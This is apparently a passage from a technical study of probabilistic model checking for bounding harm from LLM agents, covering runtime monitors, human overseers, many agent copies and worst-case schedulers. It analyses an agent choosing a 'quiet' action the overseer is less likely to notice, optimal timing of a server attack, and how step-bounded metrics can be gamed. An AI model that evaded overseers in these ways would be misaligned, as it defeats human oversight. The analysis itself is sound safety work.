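All the formulas in this study use "eventually" without a horizon, though the same chains would support one. A horizon of 50 decisions would limit the number of moves but not the time they take. On Frozen Lake, building and checking the chain took 15,276 seconds with DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and three seconds with Gemma 3n, although both chains have 17 states and 39 transitions. Running the language models took most of that time, so DeepSeek needed roughly 5,000 times as long for the same decisions. A step horizon would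 ignore this difference. That is harmless on a grid that waits for the next move, but it would matter for a real taxi, which keeps moving while the model computes its next move.

The sources of randomness also differ from those in the token study. Gross and colleagues fix the random seeds, so a language model always gives the same answer in the same state, and only the ice is random. The token study has no outside world, so all its randomness comes from the language model. An agent deployed on a company's systems has both sources of randomness.

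For such an agent, the natural decision to count as a step is a tool call. A horizon in tool calls limits how often the agent can affect anything outside its own text, and a developer can count the calls from ordinary logs. But the count doesn't reflect how much each call does. One call might read a file, and another might run a script that deletes 10,000 files. An agent that learns to combine many small calls into one script therefore uses fewer steps for the same work.

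### Clock ticks

ProbGuard, a monitor that learns a DTMC from records of a system's behaviour, has been tested with two different steps. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes each situation by a list of yes-or-no conditions, such as "the light ahead is red" or "the stove is on". The program counts how often one combination of conditions follows another in the records and uses the frequencies as transition probabilities. During operation, PRISM computes the probability that the system will stay safe, and the monitor intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold.

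In the driving experiments, one step is one 100-millisecond control cycle of the Apollo driving software. Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and is not a language model. Because the cycle has a fixed length, steps convert directly to seconds. One rule requires the car to respond to a yellow light within 100 steps, or 10 seconds, and the rule for traffic jams allows 200 steps, or 20 seconds.

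Small counting errors matter when the horizon is only a few steps. The limit for an emergency stop at a red light is two steps, or 0.2 seconds. ProbGuard enforces such limits with a countdown, but as Wang and colleagues define it, the countdown still accepts a response one step late. The extra step lengthens a ten-second limit by 1 per cent and the emergency-stop limit by 50 per cent.

A horizon counted in ticks limits real time but misses whatever happens between two ticks. If a car entered and left a dangerous state within 100 milliseconds, the records would not show it. The monitor also takes about 101 milliseconds to make one prediction, slightly longer than one step of the model, and Wang and colleagues suggest predicting only once every ten cycles.

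Short ticks also make the chain harder to learn. In the driving data, the car stays in the same combination of conditions with a probability above 99.9 per cent per cycle, so each combination lasts more than 100 seconds on average. If the true chance of leaving is 0.1 per cent per cycle, an error of 0.1 percentage points could double the estimate or reduce it to zero. One statistical method that Wang and colleagues consider multiplies errors by a factor that was at most 481 in their household experiments but between 10 million and 100 million in driving.

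The guarantee for driving is therefore weaker, and requires between 185 and 1,016 records per scenario. It allows an error of ten percentage points, which is 100 times a threshold of 0.1 per cent. The experiments used only 30 records per scenario, so they test whether the warnings are useful but do not certify anything. At a setting that produced no false alarms, the monitor warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a stricter setting with a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent, so it is weak evidence that the monitor works.

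In the household experiments, the agent is GPT-4o-mini and one step is one action, with no fixed duration. Without the monitor, 40.63 per cent of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.38 per cent of its tasks. When the monitor warned the agent and let it reconsider, these figures fell to 14.07 and 47.74 per cent. When the monitor stopped the agent instead, only 2.60 per cent of runs were unsafe, but the agent completed only 10.42 per cent of its tasks.

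One household rule does involve time, since it forbids the agent from leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Wang and colleagues make "ten minutes have passed" one of the conditions. This puts the clock in the state, so the steps can remain untimed. But the learned probability that this condition becomes true at the next step depends on how long the agent's steps took in the records.

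### How rare these studies are

Of the 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 13 rely on temporal logic and only one, ProbGuard, relies on probabilistic models. ProbGuard runs PCTL queries in PRISM, so it is a real example of PCTL checking for an LLM agent.

The count of one is probably too low. The 38 do not include the work of Gross and colleagues, even though it checks a language model's decisions against PCTL formulas. When the survey team repeated its search in September 2026, it found ten earlier papers that the first search had missed and that seemed eligible. They include AgentGuard, the system that learns an MDP while an agent runs. Even so, the literature is only a handful of studies, and each defines a step differently.

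According to the survey, existing verified systems handle plans of only five to 30 actions, whereas realistic programming tasks may take hundreds. No result in this literature comes close to supporting a guarantee about 1,000 actions.

### Changes of abstract state

In the embedded chain of the three-state agent, a step is a change of state. The modeller chooses the states, so the number of steps depends on how detailed the model is.

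Suppose the agent writes a log entry just before each out-of-scope action, and the modeller adds a state for this between operating and exposed. Each exposure now takes three transitions instead of two, so 24 transitions allow eight exposures instead of 12. The probability of harm within 24 transitions falls from about 0.114 to 1 − 0.99^8, or about 0.077, even though the agent is no safer. If writing the entry takes one second on average, the probability of harm within 24 hours changes by less than one in ten million.

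Other descriptions of the same agent have larger effects:

| Description of the agent | Harm within 24 transitions | Harm within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| three states | 0.114 | 0.00474 |
| one log entry before each exposure | 0.077 | 0.00474 |
| ten log entries before each exposure | 0.020 | 0.00474 |
| one log entry per hour of normal work | 0.0024 | 0.00474 |
| thinking and calling a tool, alternating every millisecond | about one in a billion | 0.00474 |

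With 23 log entries before each exposure, harm within 24 transitions becomes impossible, because the agent needs 24 transitions just to become exposed.

This gives developers an incentive to add detail to their models. If a regulator sets a threshold of 10 per cent for harm within 24 transitions, the three-state model fails and the model with one log entry passes. A developer may add detail honestly, since a more detailed model is usually better, but a regulator who compares two developers by this number would still tend to favour the one with the more finely divided model. Developers also have a reason not to make their models easier to read by merging states, because doing so would raise the reported risk.

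ProbGuard records a step for every control cycle or agent action, even if none of the conditions that define its states changes, so adding conditions creates more states but not more steps. The length of the control cycle and the definition of an action still affect the count, but an outsider can check both without studying the model's states.

### Which bounds survive a change of detail

A theory of equivalent models lets us determine exactly which properties a change of detail can affect. The relevant relation is weak bisimulation, one of several that Baier, Katoen, Hermanns and Wolf compared for discrete-time and continuous-time chains in 2005. It groups states with the same labels and ignores moves within a group. In a DTMC, all states in a group must have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups when they leave, and in a CTMC they must have the same rate of moving to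 each.

In the embedded chain, the operating and logging states can form such a group if no label distinguishes them. Both lead to the exposed state with certainty, directly or after a move inside the group. An unbounded until depends only on the order in which a path visits the groups, so the log entry doesn't change its probability, and the probability of eventual harm is still 1. A step-bounded until depends on the number of moves, including those inside a group, so weak bisimulation doesn't preserve it.

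Time-bounded until probabilities, unlike step-bounded ones, stay the same when a group of CTMC states is split, provided every state in the group has the same rate of moving to any given other group. The time spent in the group then has the same exponential distribution however the system moves inside it. The hourly log entry meets this condition if the agent oversteps at 0.02 per hour while writing the entry, as it does during other work.

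The log entry before each exposure does not meet this condition exactly. An operating agent must now write the entry before it can become exposed, so the two states have different transition rates to the exposed state. The 24-hour probability therefore changes, though by a negligible amount. If each entry took an hour, the change would no longer be negligible and would reflect a real delay in the agent's behaviour.

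Ordinary bisimulation, which justified merging the states of the craps game, preserves step-bounded until. But it requires matching probabilities at every step, and an agent that is about to write a log entry doesn't match one that has just written it.

A modeller who wants a count that survives such changes can put it in the state. Let n be the number of exposures so far, and require

P≤p [ F (harm ∧ n ≤ 12) ].

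This formula has no step bound, and extra log entries don't change n, so the probability is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 0.114, for every description of the agent in the table. The model stays finite if the counter stops at 13.

### Safety-critical opportunities

Counting exposures is a simple case of counting the occasions when a system could break a safety rule. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this unit to analyse agents that forget their instructions. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to request approval before deleting any email. After some unrelated exchanges, the user asks the agent to resume, and it starts deleting emails without asking.

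The benchmark has 103 scenarios, each in four versions. The versions differ in whether the user repeats the safety rule in the latest request or leaves it in the earlier conversation, and in whether that conversation is short or long. A failure counts as a GHOST event if the agent completes the task safely when the user repeats the rule but unsafely when the user doesn't. For GPT-5.5, this happened in 11.5 per cent of matched pairs (95 per cent confidence interval 6.4 to 17.1 per cent). Across the seven models tested, the rate ranged from 6.8 to 27.8 per cent.

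The theoretical part considers a sequence of opportunities for a violation. Suppose that after every history without a violation, the next opportunity produces one with probability at least ε. Each opportunity then multiplies the probability of remaining safe by at most 1 − ε, so the probability of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. The opportunities need not be independent. The chance of a violation at each one may depend on everything that came before, as long as it never falls below ε.

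This is a lower bound, so it can show that a system violates a harm property but not that it satisfies one. To show the latter, a developer needs an upper bound. If the chance of a violation is at most ε after every safe history, then by the same reasoning the probability of a violation within n opportunities is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n. In the three-state agent, each exposure ends in harm with probability exactly 0.01, so the two bounds are equal.

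The measured 11.5 per cent is an average over scenarios, so it would be a mistake to use it as ε, which has to hold after every safe history. Using it would imply that the probability of a violation within ten opportunities is at least 70 per cent. But if an agent always failed in a few scenarios and never in the others, its average could be 11.5 per cent while most users never saw a violation, however long they continued.

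Shen and colleagues also prove that a violation becomes certain in the long run if the minimum chances at successive opportunities add up to infinity. Positive chances alone are not enough. If the chances are 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on, they add up to 2 per cent, and the total probability of a violation cannot exceed that. An agent whose safeguards improve fast enough could therefore remain safe indefinitely with high probability.

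An opportunity horizon excludes harmless turns and log entries, but it doesn't show how often opportunities arise. At the three-state agent's original rates, 12 exposures take about 25 days. The horizon also depends on a complete list of what counts as an opportunity. If the list omits changes to backup settings, the bound doesn't cover harm caused by those changes. The count also depends on how large an opportunity is, since deleting 100 emails might count as 100 opportunities or as one.

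### One decision at a time

The shortest possible horizon is a single decision. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action before the agent takes it and rejects the action if the risk is too high. Because nobody knows the correct theory of how the world works, the guardrail has to consider several.

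It assigns each theory a posterior probability, which measures how plausible the theory is given the data so far. It then looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic by maximising the product of the posterior probability and the probability of harm under that theory. It uses the harm probability under the chosen theory as the upper bound.

Suppose one theory has posterior probability 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.001, and a second has posterior probability 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.2. Multiplying the two probabilities for each theory gives 0.0009 and 0.02, so the guardrail chooses the second theory and reports a bound of 0.2. A posterior-weighted average over the two theories would give 0.021. If later data reduced the second theory's posterior probability to 0.001, the guardrail would switch to the first and report about 0.001.

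Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent observations from a fixed source, the true probability of harm eventually stays at or below this bound. The proof requires a countable set of theories that includes the true one, and the true theory must start with a positive probability. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

The bound applies to one action in one situation, so a guarantee about many actions requires a further calculation. Suppose the guardrail's bounds are all correct and the guardrail allows only actions whose chance of harm is at most 0.1 per cent. Over 1,000 actions, the probability of harm could still reach 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. To keep the total below 0.1 per cent, the limit for each action would have to be about one in a million.

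This calculation assumes that "harm" means harm caused directly by the action. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition open, and it could include harm that occurs much later. In that case the risk of each action already covers a longer period, so adding up the risks of successive actions may count the same harm several times.

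## What happens to the bound when the AI acts faster, irregularly or in many copies?

Suppose the developer of the three-state agent switches to a language model that runs ten times as fast. The agent then oversteps ten times as often and does its damage at ten times the rate. The effect on a harm property depends heavily on whether the human overseer also becomes faster:

| Change to the rates | Harm within 24 transitions | Harm within 24 hours |
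|---|---|---|
| none | 0.114 | 0.00474 |
| all three rates tenfold | 0.114 | 0.0467 |
| agent's two rates twofold | 0.213 | 0.0186 |
| agent's two rates tenfold | 0.685 | 0.347 |
| agent's two rates tenfold, human's rate a hundredfold | 0.012 | 0.0048 |

If all three rates rise tenfold, 24 hours of the faster system are equivalent to 240 hours of the original, and only the time-bounded probability changes.

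If only the agent speeds up, it becomes exposed ten times as often, and each exposure is about nine times as likely to end in harm. The two effects multiply. For an agent that runs f times as fast, the hourly rate of harm is roughly

0.02f × 0.06f / (5.94 + 0.06f).

The first factor is the rate of overstepping, and the rest is the chance that the damage happens before the human acts. While f is small, the denominator barely changes, so the rate of harm grows almost with the square of f. Doubling the agent's speed nearly quadruples the rate, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 92. The 24-hour probability rises only 73-fold because it levels off as it approaches 1. At f = 99, the agent and the human are equally quick. When f is much larger, the damage nearly always happens first, so the rate of harm grows only in proportion to f.

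To bring the 24-hour probability back to about where it started, the human would have to respond 100 times as quickly, in six seconds on average instead of ten minutes, which calls for an automatic monitor. In this case the probability within 24 transitions falls to about a tenth of its original value, although the agent is no safer over a day. A step-bounded probability is therefore unaffected by changes of speed only if everything speeds up by the same factor.

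Human overseers are unlikely to keep up with the agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports on a study of Anthropic's staff, which found that by August 2026 the agents an employee directs interactively were working six times as many hours as the employee. It also reports that these agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) makes the weaker claim that waiting for human input accounted for 80 per cent of session delays, but both articles describe human attention as the limit.

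The race between agent and overseer in the three-state model begins only when the agent acts without asking. If the agent waits for approval, a slow overseer mostly causes delay. When 80 per cent of a session is waiting, a model ten times as fast shortens the session by only 18 per cent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of its coding agent Claude Code, found that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so many of them were still watching. But a faster agent leaves less time to interrupt it before it does harm.

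### Many copies

If n independent copies of an agent each do harm with probability x, the probability that at least one does harm is 1 − (1 − x)^n. For the three-state agent over 24 hours, this probability is 0.0464 with ten copies and 0.378 with a hundred. The result for ten copies is almost the same as for one agent with all its rates multiplied by ten, since both amount to 240 hours of work.

The union bound is simpler and does not require the copies to be independent. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that at least one of 100 copies causes harm is at most 100 × 0.00474, or 0.474. A developer who wants to keep the total probability below a threshold p can divide p among the copies and check each copy against its share.

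Each agent's share of the limit becomes very small at the scale at which companies already work. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI systems do inside such companies and how well people oversee them. Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports one of these figures, that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Keeping the daily probability of harm from that many agents below 0.1 per cent would require a limit of about one in 30 million for each. If they resembled the three-state agent, whose rates are invented, together they would do harm about 142 times a day. The union bound would then show only that the probability of harm is at most about 142, which is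 useless because no probability exceeds 1.

Copies create another problem for step horizons, because the property has to specify whose steps count. Soni also reports that a screen checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that the screen made more than a billion decisions in August. That is over 1,000 per agent per day, but more than 370 per second for the whole fleet. A horizon of 1,000 actions would cover most of a day if each agent had its own count, but less than three seconds if they shared one.

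For 100 copies of the three-state agent, the first 24 transitions across the whole group take about six hours, and the probability of harm during them is at most 0.114. If each copy makes 24 transitions, the probability that at least one causes harm is 0.99999.

### What the copies have in common

Copies of one agent are rarely independent. They run the same model, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others, and a faulty update reaches all of them at once.

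Suppose that on one day in 100 such a fault raises each copy's chance of harm to 30 per cent, and that on other days the chance is 0.176 per cent. Each copy's overall probability is still 0.00474. The probability that at least one of 100 copies does harm falls from 0.378 to about 0.17, because the harms cluster on the days with the fault. But on those days about 30 copies do harm. The probability of ten or more harms in a day is 1 per cent, compared with less than one in ten billion if the copies are independent.

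With a shared cause of this kind, the independence formula overestimates the probability of at least one harm and greatly underestimates the probability of a large one. If the harm property covers any harm, the union bound is still a valid upper bound. If several simultaneous harms are worse than the same number spread over a year, the label "harm" should describe the larger event, such as ten copies in the harm state at once, and the model has to include the shared fault.

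Sharing an overseer changes the risk of each copy. Suppose one human watches 100 copies and can stop only one action at a time, still at a rate of 5.94 per hour. Together the copies overstep about twice an hour, so the human is busy a third of the time and some exposed copies have to wait to be stopped. The probability of at least one harm within 24 hours rises to about 0.49.

This is above 0.474, the limit that the union bound seemed to guarantee. The union bound still holds, but the 0.00474 came from a model in which each copy has its own overseer, and that figure no longer applies to any copy. With 297 copies, oversteps would arrive as fast as the human can stop them, and the queue would keep growing.

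An analyst can model 100 identical copies up to the first harm as a CTMC with 102 states, one for each number of exposed copies from 0 to 100 and one for harm. The copies are interchangeable, so the analyst only needs to track how many are exposed. Tracking the three states of each copy separately would give 3^100 combinations.

### Irregular delays

Much of what software does is not memoryless, unlike an exponential delay. An agent that sits idle and then makes 50 tool calls in a minute is far more likely to make a call just after another call than after an hour of silence. An alert in a queue has to wait for the alerts ahead of it. At 1:59 a.m., a job scheduled for 2 a.m. has exactly one minute left to wait.

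Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code illustrate how badly the assumption of exponential durations can fit. The study measured turns, each lasting from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds, and by early January 2026 one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. If turns were exponential with that median, one in 1,000 would exceed seven and a half minutes, and fewer than one in 10^18 would reach 45 minutes.

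Between October and January, the longest turns also nearly doubled in length while the median hardly changed, so a model fitted to the median would not have shown the increase. However, these turns come from many users and tasks. Turn lengths could be roughly exponential within each kind of task, and the long tail could come from mixing them.

The shape of a delay's distribution can matter as much as its mean. The three-state agent takes 50 hours on average to overstep, and here are three distributions with that mean. In the first, the agent passes through two stages that average 25 hours each. The second is the exponential delay used so far. In the third, half the delays average five hours and half average 95, so oversteps tend to come in bursts.

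| Delay before an overstep (mean 50 hours) | Harm within 1 hour | Harm within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| two stages | 0.0000056 | 0.0026 |
| exponential | 0.000166 | 0.0047 |
| half short, half long | 0.00083 | 0.012 |

Within one hour, the bursty agent is about 150 times as likely to do harm as the two-stage agent. Over 24 hours the ratio is less than five. These probabilities differ although the mean time to harm is about 209 days for all three. The exponential model stays under a harm threshold of half a per cent over 24 hours, but using it to assess the bursty agent would wrongly pass that agent.

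These figures assume that the horizon starts when the agent has just begun normal work. If it started at a random moment in a long deployment, the expected number of oversteps in the next hour would be almost exactly 0.02 for all three, and the one-hour probabilities of harm would be nearly equal. A harm property for irregular delays should therefore specify when the horizon starts as well as how long it is.

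For the overseer's delay, by contrast, the mean matters much more than the shape of the distribution. At a rate of 0.06 per hour, the damage takes nearly 17 hours on average, much longer than the human's response, so the chance that it comes first is roughly 0.06 times the mean response time in hours. If the human always took exactly 10.1 minutes, the damage would come first 1.005 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for an exponential delay with the same mean.

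This helps with the sleeping overseer, whose response time looked like the weakest assumption in the model. Suppose that in 5 per cent of exposures the overseer is asleep and takes eight hours to respond. The chance that an exposure ends in harm then rises from 1 to 2.9 per cent. The mean response time is now 34 minutes, and an exponential delay with that mean would put the chance of harm at 3.3 per cent. Using the original mean of ten minutes therefore caused a much larger error than assuming an exponential delay.

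The overseer's mean response time is enough to estimate the probability of harm only because the damage is slow and memoryless. If a script always took 30 minutes to delete the files, an overseer whose response time was exponentially distributed with a mean of 10.1 minutes would be too late in 5 per cent of cases, while an overseer who always responded in 10.1 minutes would never be too late.

### Stages and semi-Markov models

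The two-stage delay in the table has an Erlang distribution, which describes the sum of independent exponential delays with the same rate. The bursty delay has a hyperexponential distribution, which describes a random choice between exponential delays with different rates. Both are phase-type distributions, which describe the time a small CTMC takes to reach an absorbing state. Replacing the operating state with that small chain gives a larger CTMC, to which uniformization and its error bounds still apply.

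An Erlang delay adds states to the model and often raises the rate q. With k stages, its standard deviation is its mean divided by √k, so no finite number of stages makes the delay exactly fixed. To represent a response that takes ten minutes with a standard deviation of one minute, the modeller needs 100 stages averaging six seconds each. The fastest exit rate rises from 6 to about 600 per hour, and the number of multiplications rises with it. If the damage also had 100 stages, tracking both delays at once would take 10,000 states for an exposure.

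A semi-Markov model avoids the stages by allowing any distribution for the time spent in a state. Let g(s, s′, u) be the probability density of leaving state s after exactly u hours and going to s′. For states that are neither goal states nor failed states, the integral equation for bounded until becomes

x(s, t) = Σ ∫₀ᵗ g(s, s′, u) · x(s′, t − u) du, summed over all states s′.

In a CTMC, g(s, s′, u) is P(s, s′) · E(s) e^(−E(s)u), which gives back the earlier equation.

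Uniformization no longer works directly, because the chance of leaving a state depends on how long the system has been there. A program has to solve the equation on a grid of times. With one-minute intervals, 24 hours have 1,440 grid points. The value at each point depends on the values for all shorter times, so every transition requires about a million multiplications. The grid also introduces an error that the analyst has to bound separately.

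The clock in a semi-Markov model restarts at every transition, so the model cannot represent a timer that keeps running while the system changes state. For example, it cannot represent a job due at 2 a.m. unless the state includes the time of day.

Changing the delay doesn't affect the embedded chain. If the stages of a delay don't count as steps, the probability of harm within 24 transitions is 0.114 for every delay in the table, so a step-bounded property can't distinguish the bursty agent from the others.

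### Rates that change during the day

An overseer may be slower at night, and an agent may have more work at some hours. The simplest model keeps the rates constant within each part of the day and changes them only when the next part begins. Burak (2014) models a call centre this way in *Multi-step Uniformization with Steady-State Detection in Nonstationary M/M/s Queuing Systems*. Forecasts of a call centre's load usually come as averages over 5 to 30 minutes, and the number of staff changes with the shifts. Burak's program runs uniformization on the first interval and uses the resulting distribution over states as the starting point for the next.

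Suppose the three-state agent's overseer works at the usual rate of 5.94 per hour for the first 12 hours and at a tenth of that rate for the next 12. The first half contributes 0.0024 to the probability of harm, as before, and the second contributes 0.0188, for a total of 0.021. Using the overseer's average rate for the whole day would give only 0.0085, because compared with that average, the slow hours add far more risk than the fast hours remove.

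The truncation errors of the intervals add up, so the analyst divides the tolerance among the intervals. The smaller tolerances again require little extra computation. Burak estimates that tightening the tolerance from 10^−7 to 10^−13 takes only 6 per cent more multiplications when the average number of steps is 4,095.

The same method handles scheduled jobs. If a job runs at 2 a.m., the program computes the distribution up to that time, multiplies it once by a table of probabilities for what the job might do, such as a 1 per cent chance of moving an operating agent to exposed, and then continues from the result.

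When rates change continuously, the uniformization rate can change with them. The number of steps in an interval still has a Poisson distribution, with a mean equal to the integral of that rate over the interval. But the probability of moving to each state now depends on when the step happens. *On-the-fly Uniformization of Time-Inhomogeneous Infinite Markov Population Models* (Andreychenko, Crouzen and colleagues, 2010) builds on earlier work that replaces each of these probabilities with its smallest value in the interval. In the paper's example, a cell produces messenger RNA faster as its volume doubles over an hour.

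This makes every computed probability a lower bound, and the probabilities no longer add up to 1. As with the reduced trees of tokens, checking a harm property requires counting all the missing probability as harm. Longer intervals lose more probability, so the program divides the horizon into short intervals.

### Estimating the rates from logs

All these models need rates, and for a deployed agent most of those rates will have to come from timestamped records. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework called ULTIMATE that connects such records to a model checker. One of its examples is a robot that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. A CTMC describes how the robot picks up the coat, and a CSL formula gives the probability that it succeeds within 90 seconds.

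The robot's attempt rate is estimated from a list of observed durations that begins 47, 92 and 61 seconds. The mean of these three is 66.7 seconds, which gives a rate of 0.015 per second and a 74 per cent chance that the robot completes at least one attempt in time. The framework can also use a Bayesian estimator, which combines the observations with a prior value.

When several moves are possible from a state, the rate of each is usually estimated by dividing the number of times it happened by the total time spent in the state. For example, according to Soni's figures for Anthropic, the screen blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or at least 21,000. With 30,000 agents running throughout the month, that is about 22 million agent-hours, so the rate is roughly 0.00095 blocks per agent-hour, or one per agent every 44 days.

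With so many events, the random error is only about 1 per cent, but some blocked actions may have been harmless, and the count omits harmful actions that the screen missed. The three-state agent's log also understates how often the agent oversteps, because it omits exposures that nobody noticed and that did no damage. Estimates of the human's speed should include the time so far of any exposure still open when the log ends. Leaving it out would make the human seem faster than they are, since long exposures are the most likely to be cut off.

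For a harm property, the most important rate is usually the one with the fewest observations. Suppose a log of the three-state agent covers 2,000 hours of normal work and 40 exposures, which lasted 6.7 hours in total, and the human stopped every one before it caused damage. The estimated rates are then 0.02 oversteps per hour and six human interventions per hour of exposure, both close to the true values. But the estimated damage rate is zero, so the checker would report that harm is impossible.

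An analyst who wants a safe bound can use confidence limits instead. With roughly 95 per cent joint confidence, the agent oversteps at most 0.028 times per hour, the human intervenes at least 4.2 times per hour of exposure, and the damage rate is at most 0.61 per hour. Harm becomes more likely as the agent oversteps more often, the human intervenes less often or the damage rate rises, so the worst case sets all three rates at these limits. The probability of harm within 24 hours is then 0.081, about 17 times the true value. The log is therefore enough to show that the probability is below 10 per cent, but not that it is below half a per cent.

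A Bayesian estimate of the damage rate is never zero, but reducing it to a single number can hide how uncertain it is. Suppose the analyst's prior is equivalent to having seen one harm in ten hours of exposure. After another 6.7 hours without harm, the mean estimate is 1/16.7, or about 0.06 per hour. With that rate, the model again gives a probability of 0.00474, which is below the threshold of half a per cent, so the agent passes. Yet under the same Bayesian estimate, there is a 35 per cent chance that the damage rate is high enough to put the true probability above the threshold.

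ULTIMATE works with single numbers of this kind. In Calinescu and colleagues' algorithm, each inference function returns one value, which the program assigns to the parameter before running the model checker. The probability that the robot picks up the coat then becomes a fixed parameter of a second model, which describes the whole dressing session, so the final result does not reflect any uncertainty about the first rate. This is probably adequate for choosing between ways of dressing someone. For a harm property, the analyst should repeat the calculation over the range of plausible rates and report either the share of that range in which the agent passes or the worst case.

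An uncertain damage rate is also a shared cause of harm if 100 copies have the same rate, because a high value affects all of them. Averaged over the Bayesian estimate, the probability that at least one copy does harm within 24 hours is about 32 per cent, slightly lower than the 37.8 per cent for a known rate of 0.06. The probability of three or more harms is 3.3 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for the known rate.

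## What changes when the AI's choices are left open?

The calculations so far treat the agent's behaviour as random, with known probabilities or rates. But the developer may not know how an AI system will choose between several actions. Gross and colleagues dealt with this by querying the language model for its decision in every state, though its decisions could change after an update. A more cautious approach is to leave the choices open and require the harm property to hold for every scheduler (a rule for making the choices). The checker then searches for the scheduler with the highest probability of harm.

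### A fast action and a quiet one

Suppose the three-state agent, once exposed, can act fast or quietly. The fast action is the behaviour described so far. The quiet action is slightly less likely to do damage at each step, but the human is much less likely to notice it:

| Action when exposed | To operating | Stays exposed | To harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| quiet | 0.092 | 0.9 | 0.008 |

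With one step left, the fast action is more dangerous, with a 0.01 probability of harm against 0.008 for the quiet action. With two steps left, starting with the fast action still gives 0.01, because an agent that the human has stopped needs the last step to become exposed again. Starting with the quiet action gives 0.008 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.017, because the agent will probably still be exposed and can act fast on the last step. The recurrence now takes the maximum over the two actions at each step, and the quiet action also gives the maximum whenever more than two steps are left.

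Starting from the operating state, the probability of harm within 24 steps is 0.114 if the agent always acts fast, 0.156 if it always acts quietly, and 0.158 if it acts quietly until the last step. An analyst who checked only the "always fast" and "always quiet" rules would wrongly conclude that the agent satisfies a threshold of 0.157.

For bounded until, a scheduler can reach the maximum probability by knowing only the current state and the number of steps taken. Jansen proves this by induction in *Model checking PCTL on MDPs*. With no steps left, the choice has no effect. If the best choices with n steps left are known, the best choice with n + 1 left is the action with the highest average value after the move. This calculation doesn't depend on how the system reached its current state or on the time of day, so the maximum over step-counting schedulers also covers an agent with a clock.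 For unbounded until, a fixed choice in each state is enough to reach the maximum.

The gain from counting steps can be larger than in the three-state agent. In an example that Jansen reproduces, the highest probability of reaching the goal within three steps is 5/16, but either fixed choice gives 1/4.

### What a clock adds

A continuous-time Markov decision process (CTMDP) gives each action its own rates. For the three-state agent, the fast action keeps the original rates. Multiplying the quiet action's step probabilities by six gives rates of 0.552 per hour for the human and 0.048 for the damage. A quiet exposure therefore lasts 100 minutes on average and ends in harm 8 per cent of the time.

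If the AI always acts quietly, the probability of harm within 24 hours rises from 0.0047 to 0.0341. An AI that can also track the time could raise it further by switching to the fast action for the last two and a half minutes, but this adds less than 0.00002.

Time matters more in an example from *Efficient Computation of Time-Bounded Reachability Probabilities in Uniform Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Haverkort and colleagues, 2004). An agent waits an average of half an hour for access to a server. It can then attack directly, which takes an hour on average, or in two stages that average half an hour each. All these delays are exponentially distributed, and the time horizon is two hours.

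Both attacks have the same mean duration, but the two-stage attack is less likely to be very short or very long. With half an hour left, the direct attack succeeds with probability 0.39 and the two-stage attack with probability 0.26. With two hours left, the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.91. The direct attack is more likely to succeed when less than about 75 minutes remain, and the two-stage attack is more likely to succeed when more time remains.

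An agent without a clock doesn't know how long it waited for access. Its best plan is to use the two-stage attack every time, which succeeds within the two hours with probability 0.762. An agent that checks a clock when it gains access can choose the direct attack if less than 75 minutes remain, which raises the probability to 0.774.

A scheduler without a clock, also called time-abstract, can still use the sequence of states. Baier and colleagues prove that, if every state has the same exit rate, a scheduler that uses only the current state and the step count does as well as one that uses the whole sequence. Choosing at random gives no advantage, so an agent that samples its actions is no more dangerous in the worst case than one that picks them deterministically. A fixed choice in each state can fall short of the maximum. Baier and colleagues remark in passing that fixed choices suffice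 for step horizons in discrete time, but both examples in the previous part contradict this.

### The algorithm for a single exit rate

Baier and colleagues call a CTMDP uniform if all its states and actions have the same exit rate. The number of steps within the horizon then has the same Poisson distribution whatever the agent chooses. Let Tᵢ be the probability that at least i steps occur within the horizon. Harm at the i-th step counts only if that step happens in time, so a scheduler that maximizes the probability of harm weights it by Tᵢ.

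The algorithm chooses a last step k, beyond which the Poisson probability is less than the tolerance, and works backwards. In a slightly rearranged form, the value of being in state s just before step i is

vᵢ(s) = max over actions α of [ P(s, α, harm) · Tᵢ + Σ P(s, α, s′) · vᵢ₊₁(s′) ],

where the sum covers all states other than harm, and all values after step k are zero. The truncation also leaves out the small part of each Tᵢ that comes from more than k steps. The result is at most the true maximum and falls short of it by no more than the tolerance.

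The attack on the server fits this form once we give the direct attack a self-loop that raises its exit rate to 2 per hour. The average number of steps in two hours is then four. The probability of reaching step 2 within the two hours is 0.908, step 3 is 0.762 and step 4 is 0.567. The two-stage attack always succeeds at step 3, so its probability of causing harm in time is 0.762. The direct attack has a one in two chance of succeeding at each step from step 2 until it succeeds, so its probability is 0.454 + 0.190 + 0.071 and so on, or 0.748 in total.

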